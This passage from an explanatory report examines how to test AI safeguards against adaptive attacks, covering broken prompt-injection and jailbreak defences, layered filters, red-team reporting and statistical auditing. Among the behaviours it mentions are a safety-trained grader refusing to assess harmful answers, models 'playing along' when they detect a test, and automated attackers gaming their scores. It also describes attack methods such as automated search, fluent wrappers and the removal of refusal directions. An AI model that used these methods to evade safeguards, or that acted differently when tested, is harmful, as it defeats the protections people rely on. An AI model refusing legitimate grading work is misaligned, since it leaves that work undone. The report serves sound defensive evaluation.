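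*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. The standard attacks of the time followed the gradient, which shows which small changes to an image will most increase the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences interfered with the gradient, so the standard attacks failed to find images that would fool the classifier, although such images still existed. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradient or worked around it, and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly under the conditions that the designers had set.

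One of these defences recoded the colours of each pixel in a form that blocks the gradient. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported that the classifier still got 80% of attacked images right. The new attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone gives about 50%, so the recoding had weakened the classifier even though it improved the original test result. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the more modest claims made by the designers of the two defences that did not interfere with the gradient.

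By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen of these defences and got past all of them. Often, the designers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without asking what would defeat the new one. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. So when a company reports that it "used adaptive attacks", an auditor still needs to know what the attackers changed for this safeguard.

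Nasr and colleagues found that most researchers testing language model defences had gone back to using fixed lists of known attacks or generic automated attacks. The team broke twelve published defences by tuning its attacks to each one.

### Should the attacker have a budget?

Some of the same researchers would object to the b in V(b). Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to restrict an attacker's computing power artificially. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues also assume plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how hard it is to break.

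This is a good rule for research on defences, where tight limits on the attacker make almost any idea look successful. But a company deciding whether to release a product may never be able to stop a government laboratory, and it still needs to know whether it can stop a lone amateur. It can also limit how many messages that amateur sends. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) accordingly adds practical limits, such as computing effort, to the definition of what an attacker can do.

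The two views are compatible if testers choose the budget to match the attackers they are worried about and report results for several budgets. Athalye's example is then not a problem, because the second defence is more robust only for budgets between one and ten seconds, and no real attacker is limited to so little time. The objection does rule out choosing a budget based only on the resources the testers had.

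### Reliability, generalisation and retraining

A constraint is reliable if it holds under ordinary variation, such as typing errors, slang and customers who change the subject. Testers can estimate reliability by sampling typical conversations, but sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. An attacker searches for that failure deliberately. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, warns against presenting evidence that a system withstands random corruption as evidence that it withstands an adaptive adversary. The reverse inference is safer, since a system that withstands a powerful attacker will probably withstand random corruption too.

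Generalisation concerns whether a constraint holds across different subjects. A chatbot might refuse to help with explosives, which its developer covered in training, but answer questions about poisons, which the developer forgot. Asking openly about poison is a plain violation, so failing to refuse means that the constraint is not fully present. The gap also makes the constraint less robust, because an attacker can try one topic after another until they find it.

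When a company makes a model's weights public, anyone can retrain the model, which is a different threat from a cleverly worded message. Researchers on image classifiers seldom considered this threat, since an attacker who can retrain a classifier can easily make it inaccurate. Rando and colleagues explain that language models are different because the attacker wants harmful information from the model and doesn't mind damaging its other abilities. Lee and colleagues nearly eliminated refusals in six models with 100 training examples, a number that many amateurs could put together. A low V(b) measured against people who can only type messages is therefore very little evidence about people who hold the weights, and an auditor of an open model needs a separate figure for them.

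### Novices, experts and new techniques

Suppose novices have a 2% chance of breaking the chatbot's weapons rule in two weeks and experts have a 90% chance. The constraint is then robust against novices but not against experts, and there is no need to average the two figures or choose between them. Whether the chain should accept this depends on how much harm each group could do with the chatbot's help, and an expert chemist may gain little from that help.

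The harder problem is that novices can get attacks from experts. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, but such a person can still buy a jailbreak or copy one from social media. Their hypothetical developer therefore has its red team search black markets and social media, as users would, and buys jailbreaks that a novice could afford. In the formula, A has to include every attack that novices can get, even those they could never have invented. The 2% figure may be badly wrong within a day of an expert publishing a working method.

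The same reasoning applies when a constraint passes its tests in December and a newly published technique breaks it in January. If attackers could have found the technique in December with the knowledge and tools they had, V(b) was already high and the testers missed it. This happened with the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke using only well-known tools. If the technique depends on something that did not exist in December, such as a more capable AI model that can write attacks, V(b) rose in January and the December finding may have been correct at the time.

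## Experiments in which present safeguards fail under attack

Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their designers' own tests. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the twelve.

Three of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are filters, and two rely on a check that attackers are not supposed to know about. The team tested two of the twelve against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection.

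It used four classes of attack. In automated search, a language model writes candidate attacks, a scoring system rates the results, and the model revises the best attacks. Reinforcement learning follows a similar loop but also retrains the attacking model to earn higher scores. Gradient methods, which had worked well on image classifiers, were unreliable against language models. The fourth class was attacks written by human experts and amateurs. The team checked successful attacks by hand because automated attackers sometimes learn to earn a high score without defeating the safeguard.

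Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable across the twelve defences, so the results do not rank them. Eight defences faced simulated office tasks, two faced a list of harmful requests, and two faced other tests based on their designers' papers. Making an office assistant send an unwanted email is different from making a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, even if both attacks work 90% of the time.

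### Two defences made of instructions

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are meant to keep an AI agent on the user's task while it reads untrusted text. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols and adds an instruction to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated messages, calendars and travel bookings. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the hidden instructions. The fixed attack was a standard template from the benchmark. The adaptive search had up to 800 tries at each of 80 scenarios.

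| Defence | Underlying model | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| None | Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| None | MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
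| Spotlighting | Llama 3.3 70B | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 100% | 17 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | MetaSecAlign 70B | 4% | 99% | 37 |

The team reports that the fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time and the adaptive search more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure comes from testing Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist prompt injection. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time, so the low score is due mostly to the model. On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference even to the fixed attack.

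GPT-5 Mini is the exception to the 95% figure. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, so it could not have shown whether either defence helped. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting, which suggests that Spotlighting gave this model some protection. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the success rates on GPT-5 Mini too.

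MELON, another of the twelve defences, runs the agent a second time on a dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions as before. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 when it had no information about this check, and 95% of the time when it had information about how the check worked. Keeping the design secret therefore helped a little, but not enough to make the defence dependable.

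### A competition with 500 attackers

More than 500 people entered an online competition, with $20,000 in prizes, to trick the same kinds of agents. Competitors beat all 40 challenges, although the organisers did not tell them whether a defence was running.

Both people and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people because it takes the best result from many people but only a single run of the search. Only three competitors attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

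Most individual submissions failed. Fewer than 1% worked against GPT-5 Mini protected by Spotlighting, so an average over all submissions would have made the defence look nearly perfect even though attackers had beaten it.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Researchers can learn more about individual safeguards by putting several around the same model and sending them all the same harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, using 100 requests and Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training.

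The researchers sent the requests in three forms. The plain form was the request itself. The suffix form added the same precomputed string of odd-looking text to every request. The fluent form surrounded each request with ordinary sentences, which an automated search adapted to the safeguard being tested. Each entry in the table is the share of 300 attempts that produced a harmful answer.

| Safeguard | How it works | Plain | Suffix | Fluent |
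|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own refusals only | 7% | 32% | 74% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 3% | 13% | 75% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's activations at an early stage | 3% | 32% | 75% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Looks for unusual strings of text | 7% | 32% | 74% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the activations at a middle stage | 3% | 29% | 73% |
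| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 7% | 0% | 72% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Tries several altered copies of the request and takes a vote | 3% | 5% | 65% |
| Guard model | A separate AI model that judges requests and replies | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Every arrangement looks good on plain requests, including the one with no added safeguard. The refusal-priming prompt let through only 3% of plain requests but 75% of the fluent attacks, one percentage point more than the bare model did. Each search against a safeguard had an advantage because it started with attacks that had worked on the bare model and then improved them, so the one-point difference does not show that the prompt made the model more vulnerable.

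The likelihood filter stopped every suffix attack but none of the fluent ones. The suffix was gibberish, to which the model assigns low probability, while the fluent attack used normal sentences. A developer who tested the filter only against suffix attacks would have reported complete protection.

The middle-layer probe would have done well on much of a test of whether a safeguard is present. It blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests, although it also blocked 26 of 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. It blocked none of the 300 fluent attacks.

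### A grader that refused to grade

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an AI model to judge whether each answer was harmful. The grader refused to judge 240 of the 8,003 answers, because a model with safety training may decline to discuss harmful text even when asked to assess it. Counting the missing verdicts as failed attacks would have made the safeguards look better than they were.

The first grading model's refusals came mostly where the attacks had worked. The fluent attack accounted for 197 of the 240 refusals, and a second grading model from another developer judged 152 of those answers harmful. Without the second model, the measured attack success rate on the bare model would have been 66% instead of 74%, and the six weaker safeguards would have looked 7 to 9 points stronger. The guard model's score would not have changed, because it blocked nearly all the fluent attacks before there was an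 answer to grade.

Even the corrected figures may be too low. One of the researchers read 618 of the answers, mostly difficult cases, without seeing the graders' verdicts, and judged 494 of them harmful, compared with the graders' 402. This is one person's judgement on an unrepresentative sample, but the gap between 3% and 74% is far too large for grading errors to explain.

### Safeguards that held

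The guard model kept the fluent attack's success rate at 3%, so adaptive attacks do not defeat every safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a different adaptive attack, in which a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its request. This attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, using a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the first attack.

With no safeguard, this second attack succeeded 22% of the time, so the guard model made little difference to it, and the 3% figure for the first attack is a poor guide to the second. The researchers attribute the result to the text each attack produces. The guard model recognised the first attack's added sentences as signs of a jailbreak, but the second attack rewrote the request until it looked harmless.

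Guard models can also do well on familiar tests but badly on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten of them and found a gap of 57 percentage points between results on public benchmark prompts and new ones. It suggests that high scores may reflect familiarity with the public prompts.

With all seven safeguards combined, the fluent attack succeeded 2% of the time on Vicuna. On Llama 2, a model of similar size with stronger safety training, the safeguards stopped all 300 attempts. But the combined system on Vicuna also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests in one set and 398 of 400 in another.

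Testing the safeguards one at a time made the combination look stronger than it was. When the researchers removed the guard model, the attack got past all six remaining safeguards on 57% of attempts. They had expected 47%, the share of requests on which the attack had beaten all six when each was tested separately. Some safeguards change the prompt or the answer, which changes what the others receive.

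Results for recent commercial models are more encouraging. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) sent 7,826 harmful requests to three Anthropic models and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Fixed disguises, such as codes and stock role-play, worked in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Adaptive search worked on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5, and 8.8% to Fable 5.1, which was not tested with the fixed disguises. A tester who used only the fixed disguises would have underestimated the success rate on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 at least fiftyfold.

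Some defences hold because of how the system is designed. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which an agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because hidden instructions cannot add an action to a fixed plan and their attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the test scenarios. The twelve defences they tested are therefore not a fair sample of everything available, although the omitted designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful.

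### Whether simple tests rank systems correctly

Simple safety tests give flattering scores, but they can still help a buyer choose between systems if the systems that do best on them also do best under attack. *SSP-Bench* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. It compared how models ranked on fixed tests of refusal with how they ranked on a benchmark that generates new attack prompts. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. When the fixed score also included other kinds of safety test, such as content moderation, the correlation fell to −0.04. An overall safety score may therefore be useless for predicting which systems do best under attack, even if one of its parts is informative.

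Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, found much less agreement. They tested six small open models, each combined with extra training in mathematics. Gemma-2-9B had the lowest rate of harmful answers to plain requests, at 2%. When they tried six published attack templates on each request, at least one worked 60% of the time. Phi-4-mini gave harmful answers to 14% of plain requests, and the templates did not raise this figure. Someone choosing between these two models by their plain-request scores would pick Gemma, even though it was more vulnerable to the templates.

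The templates are a fixed attack with six tries instead of one, so this result alone is weak evidence about adaptive attackers. But Ma and colleagues also ran a long gradient search against two of the models, each of which had answered no more than 10% of plain requests harmfully. The search succeeded on 40% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B and 12% to Llama-3.1-8B. The sample was only 50 requests per model, but the gap between the two is large.

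The plain test correctly identified one model, Mistral-7B, which was unsafe both with and without an attack. This may help reconcile the two studies. Plain and adversarial tests can broadly agree across a group that includes some very weak models, but among models that all pass the plain test, the remaining differences in score may be a poor guide to which is hardest to break.

Attacks also change models' safety rankings in other comparisons. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), Llama models that had seemed robust became much less safe under jailbreaks, while Claude models changed little and sometimes gave fewer harmful answers. The ranking of subjects can change too. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that violent crime had the lowest rate of unsafe answers on plain requests, 1.6%, but the largest rise under known attacks, to 16.7%. The automated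 grader wrongly flagged 38% of safe answers as unsafe, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares 15 closed models. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. The paper reports that single-message attacks succeeded in 3% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 34% against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. When attackers could continue the conversation and adapt, they succeeded in 25% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 8% against Nova 2 Lite. This reversal is evidence that a model's resistance to one kind of attack does not predict its resistance to another. Because the single messages were already attacks, the study does not test how well a model's responses to plain requests predict its resistance to either kind.

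Refusing more often can also make a model look harder to break than it is. Fable 5 returned no text to 44% of Franco's attack prompts in the two main attack classes, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that received an answer, adaptive search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. A missing answer is still a successful defence for someone who wants to prevent harm. But if Anthropic made Fable 5 more willing to answer, much of its advantage against this kind of search might disappear.

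### Whether the attackers were too strong

One objection to these experiments is that few real attackers have the resources the researchers used. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 tries per scenario and used powerful AI models to write the attacks. When they attacked filters, they gave their search the filter's confidence score after each try, which a product would not normally reveal.

Most successful attacks used far fewer tries than the limit. The median number of tries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the combinations of model and defence that the team tested with automated search. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed. In Franco's tests, about half of the successful searches against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 succeeded at the first step. Rewriting a request once to make it more persuasive, with no feedback from the model, worked on 7.6% of requests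 to Fable 5.1.

The objection about confidence scores is more serious, because an attacker who sees them can tell when a failed attempt came close. But competitors found hundreds of ways past the filters without knowing which defence they faced. They could, however, watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, an advantage many customers don't have.

Reporting results at several budgets would address both sides' concerns, as it would in the dispute over computing power. For the hardware chain's chatbot, a report might give success rates after 10, 100 and 800 tries, for attackers with and without knowledge of the filter. It would also need to cover more than one class of attack, because the guard model around Vicuna did worse against the attacker with the smaller budget.

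### Why trained refusals give way

Researchers can partly explain these failures. A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, and each choice depends on what it has already written. Ma and colleagues cite 2025 work by Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mainly affects the first few choices. If an attacker can get the model to start by agreeing, it may continue with the harmful answer.

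The fluent attack on Vicuna targeted this weakness by searching for wording that made the model likely to open with an agreeable phrase. The wording it found made that opening almost certain. The same search was much less effective at producing the phrase on Llama 2, where the attack succeeded on about 15% of requests, compared with 74% on Vicuna.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because some answers begin with a refusal and still give the attacker what they wanted. Franco read a sample of successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the answers opened with refusing, defensive or educational language. In one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the tactics as things "to recognise". A grader that read only the opening would have counted this answer as a refusal.

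In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations, meaning one pattern of change across many internal numbers. The same year, Wei and colleagues found that the weights responsible for safety are few and mostly separate from those the model needs for other work. Ma and colleagues summarise both findings.

Ma and colleagues removed the main refusal direction from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. Harmful answers to plain requests rose from 20% to 64%, while scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. This helps explain why people who can edit a model can easily remove its refusals. The team also looked for a pattern in the weights that would predict which models fail when attacked through prompts alone, but found none. Phi-4-mini, whose refusals were the most concentrated of the five models examined, resisted the attack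 templates well.

Attacks may also stop the model from recognising the request as harmful. Maple and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the largest increases under attack occur on the subjects that models refuse most reliably. The middle-layer probe on Vicuna provides some support. It blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but only 30 of 800 attack prompts, even though most of those prompts came from searches that had not targeted the probe. The signal it relied on had largely disappeared, whereas in the retrained models that Lee and colleagues studied, much of the internal signal survived after the refusals were gone. Rewording a request and retraining a model therefore probably defeat refusals in different ways.

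Training a model on known attacks may not protect it against new ones, because it may learn to recognise only the attacks it was trained on.

### From experiments to products

None of these results estimates how often attackers succeed against a finished product. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence separately, and most of the twelve were research proposals, though they included Google's Model Armor, a commercial service. Alotaibi and Ahmed used two small, old models and make no claim about the most advanced ones. Franco tested recent models, but without the full set of filters and monitoring that a company might use, and those would lower the success rates. Account bans could also stop a real attacker early.

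An attack can also count as successful without causing real harm. In some AgentDojo scenarios, the attacker's goal was to make the agent send a harmless email to the wrong person. Success in these scenarios is good evidence that a stranger can redirect the agent, but the damage in practice would depend on what else the agent had permission to do.

Products can also be weaker than the experiments suggest, because the measured rates are lower bounds. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test long conversations, which a product may allow, and their six safeguards performed worse in combination than the separate results predicted.

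Even a small difference in settings can change how often attacks succeed. Conley and Chang found that attacks over several messages succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and 43% with it on. A company that buys access to this model needs to know which setting the testers used and which one its customers will get.

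## What red teaming shows when attacks fail

When a company writes "we red-teamed the chatbot and found no way past its weapons rule," the strength of the evidence depends on how the testing was done. The company could truthfully write this whether an intern spent an afternoon pasting in prompts from a public list or four specialists spent six weeks attacking the chatbot with the filter's design in front of them. The statement alone therefore doesn't establish that the rule withstands attack. If the intern did the work, the evidence is closer to a presence test, which shows only that the rule exists.

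### What the sentence leaves out

A list of old attacks mostly tests whether the developer has already dealt with them. Developers read the papers and forums where attacks are published, and they can train a model to refuse them. OpenAI's caution about its own fixed jailbreak prompts applies to any list that has been public for long. A good score on such a list is useful evidence that the old attacks no longer work, but it provides little evidence about how the model will handle new ones.

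*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) cites a January 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues for the concern that badly designed red-teaming exercises may be "security theater", which looks protective but makes nobody safer.

Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) that a model's reported failure rate depends on how many unsuccessful attacks the testers try. A red team that finds one successful jailbreak and stops would report a 100% failure rate. If the same team also tried 99 jailbreaks that didn't work, it would report 1%. The model is equally vulnerable in both cases, so a reader can't interpret either figure without knowing when and why the testers stopped. The rate also ignores severity, even though one answer containing instructions for a biological weapon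 may matter more than a hundred minor violations.

Wang and colleagues also ask red teams to describe how their exercise differs from a real attack. Testers and criminals probably differ in skills, resources and motivation. The model may also detect that it is in an exercise and "play along", for instance when testers make threats that no ordinary user would. These differences can bias a result in either direction. Professional testers may know more than most criminals, but a criminal can keep going after the testers' contract ends.

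Some recent reports make their results easier to interpret. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* names its four families of automated attack and uses the same judges for all three models. Readers can therefore see which attacks the low success rates cover and rule out a change of judge as the reason the models' rates differ.

### One success and many failures

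A single genuine success proves that a weakness exists, but no number of failures can rule one out, because the next attack might work. Failures can still support a limited claim, such as "attacks of this kind succeed less than 4% of the time".

One successful attack refutes a company's claim that attacks are impossible, but not a report of how often they succeed. Jung and Szyller make this point about image classifiers. Some defences come with a certificate that no change to an image below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer, and one counterexample refutes it. One counterexample doesn't refute a report that attacks succeed 10% of the time, because the report already allows for failures. Similarly, "nobody can get weapons instructions from our chatbot" is false after one jailbreak, but "our attack success rate is 0.5%", which commits the company to much less, may still accurately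 describe its test.

### A score of zero

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It used to ask the user to approve each risky step. In Auto Mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) presented the evidence for making this mode the default on several of its plans.

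Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Its 72 scenarios contained hidden instructions that would have led to serious harm outside a test, such as data theft or financial fraud. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs ran each one ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode.

To see what a result like this supports, suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

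p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. If the true rate were higher than this bound, all n attacks would fail less than one time in twenty.

| Independent attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
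| 720 | 0.4% |

The 0.4% bound would be right if Trajectory Labs had run 720 separate scenarios, but it ran repeats of the same scenarios. A model that ignores a hidden instruction once will probably ignore it again, so nine repeats add less information than nine new scenarios. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) applies the same principle to trials of AI agents by not counting correlated actions within an episode as extra independent trials.

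In the extreme case, each scenario either always works or never works, so the 720 attempts amount to 72 observations and the bound is 4.1%. This bound holds however similar the repeats are, provided that the 72 scenarios are independent draws from a larger pool. It limits the share of scenarios in the pool that would succeed at least once in ten attempts, and the average success rate per attempt cannot be higher than that share. The right bound may lie between 0.4% and 4.1%, but a test with no successes contains no data on how much repeats of a scenario vary, so 4.1% is the cautious choice.

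Both bounds apply only to attacks drawn in the same way as the 72. The attackers had tuned those 72 to defeat Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those reported. Anthropic accurately describes the attacks as unseen, which means it had not trained its models on them. But nobody had adapted the attacks to Opus 5 or to Auto Mode, so the test was static for the newer models.

When the same Claude models ran without Auto Mode, with permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. Because the attacks hardly ever worked without Auto Mode, they could show almost nothing about what it adds.

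The attacks can work, since they succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its full-access mode and 5.83% of the time with its automatic review on. Their zero success rate against the newer Claude models is reasonable evidence that those models resist attacks tuned to an older one, but poor evidence about Auto Mode's classifier. Anthropic advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model.

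Other tests in the same announcement were harder for the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The test could measure an improvement because the classifier missed some attacks both before and after the change.

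### What a targeted attack added

On 26 August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a request to summarise a web page could lead Claude Code to run an attacker's code in 60–80% of a small number of trials. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of a variant succeeded in three of five and four of five, respectively. He adds that Rehberger does not present these results as a general success rate.

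Small samples are much less of a problem for successes than for failures. One verified success would have been enough to show that the weakness existed. The sample size matters only for estimating how reliably the attack works. If Rehberger had finished developing the attack before he started counting, three successes in five independent runs give a 95% lower bound of about 19% on its success rate, far above the 4.1% upper bound from the earlier test.

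The two results can both be correct. Trajectory Labs measured how often attacks from a particular pool succeed, whereas Rehberger tested whether the 0.00% success rate would hold against an attack designed for the target. In the terms used earlier for robustness, the commissioned test estimated something like the average M, and Rehberger's attack gave a lower bound on V(b), the success rate of the best attack. More data from the first pool would not have changed the second figure, because even a thousand runs of each of Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios would not have included Rehberger's attack.

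When no attack succeeded in a test, people tended to claim more than the test had shown. According to Rehberger, Boris Cherny of Anthropic posted that layered defences could reduce the success rate of unseen prompt injection attacks to approximately zero. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that Anthropic was "making big claims" and that he would love to believe them.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack on browser agents had succeeded in 129 scenarios. With that many scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. The article also reported a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

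The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. This reply suggests that they disagree about what Auto Mode is supposed to prevent, not about whether the attack worked. Anthropic had compared Auto Mode with a typical user clicking through approval prompts, and had good evidence that it does better. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands and Auto Mode caught 89%. Anthropic also warned in its announcement that Auto Mode does not eliminate risk.

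Rehberger instead compares Auto Mode with running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it, and argues that Auto Mode is no substitute. A user can accept both positions, since a classifier may be a better guard than a tired programmer and still fail against an attacker who has studied it. But a buyer who saw only "0.00%" would have had no reason to pay for isolation.

### Auditing as a series of bets

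Good red teamers use the result of each attempt to choose the next, and they stop when they find something or run out of time. Ordinary statistical tests require the tester to fix the sampling method and the number of cases in advance. A tester who reruns an ordinary significance test after every case and stops at the first positive result will eventually reject even a true hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues propose a test that remains valid however the tester chooses cases and whenever they stop.

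Their method looks for failure modes, which they define as sufficiently large groups of inputs on which a system performs below a required standard. Suppose the hardware chain requires its chatbot to refuse at least 90% of requests in any group that makes up at least 5% of all weapons requests. If questions about explosives make up at least 5% and the chatbot refuses only 70% of them, they are a failure mode.

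The method tests two opposed null hypotheses. A null hypothesis is a claim that a statistical test tries to disprove.

| Null hypothesis | Formal statement | What rejecting it means |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | R(G) ≥ q for every group G whose share of inputs is at least ε | The system has a failure mode |
| The auditor's | For some step τ ≤ m, R(Gₜ) < q at every step t ≥ τ | The system has passed this auditor's test |

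Here R(G) is the refusal rate on group G, q is the required rate (90%), ε is the minimum group size (5%), Gₜ is the group the auditor chooses at step t, and m is the maximum number of cases the auditor can use. The hypothesis about the model is that it has no failing group. The hypothesis about the auditor is that this way of choosing cases will reach a failing group within m cases and then stay on failing groups.

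To test the model's hypothesis, the auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the chatbot. Before each case, the auditor picks a group that looks weak and bets that its refusal rate is, say, 60% rather than 90%. The result of the case changes the auditor's money as follows:

- If the chatbot refuses, the money is multiplied by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds.
- If the chatbot complies, the money is multiplied by 0.4/0.1, or 4.

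If the true refusal rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average. So when no failing group exists, the auditor cannot expect a profit, however they choose groups or decide when to stop. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that £1 ever grows to £20 to 5%, so an auditor who announces a failure mode on reaching £20 has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm.

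Three violations in a row turn £1 into £64, so the audit can end after three cases. If the chatbot refuses once after each of the first two violations, the auditor has £28 after the fifth case and can also stop. Zhou and colleagues improve on this simple version by letting the auditor revise the estimated refusal rate during the audit and spread the money over different starting points, in case the weak group takes a while to find. In their experiments, the version with both changes detected failure modes best.

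Declaring a pass takes longer. The auditor has to use up the budget and then start again with £1, this time betting that the refusal rate on the chosen groups is above 90%. If the bet is on 98%, each refusal multiplies the money by about 1.09 and each violation by 0.2. Even with no violations, it takes 36 cases to reach £20. Zhou and colleagues prove that the auditor can't avoid waiting until the budget is used up. A valid procedure can declare a pass earlier no more often than its permitted error rate, here 5%, because an auditor who is still learning might find the weakness on the next case.

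### When passing means that the system is robust

Rejecting the auditor's hypothesis shows only that one auditor's strategy did not settle on a failing group. A careless auditor will get the same result from a bad system. We can conclude that the system has no failure mode only if the auditor's strategy is what Zhou and colleagues call asymptotically consistent. Such a strategy will, whenever a failing group exists and given enough cases, end up choosing groups that perform below the standard. As the budget grows without limit, the two hypotheses then become exact opposites, and passing the audit means that no failure mode exists.

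The auditor can meet this condition by sampling at random and training a model to predict where the system does badly, or by using search methods that balance trying new areas against returning to weak ones. Repeating a fixed list of old jailbreaks does not meet it, because the list may never reach the failing group.

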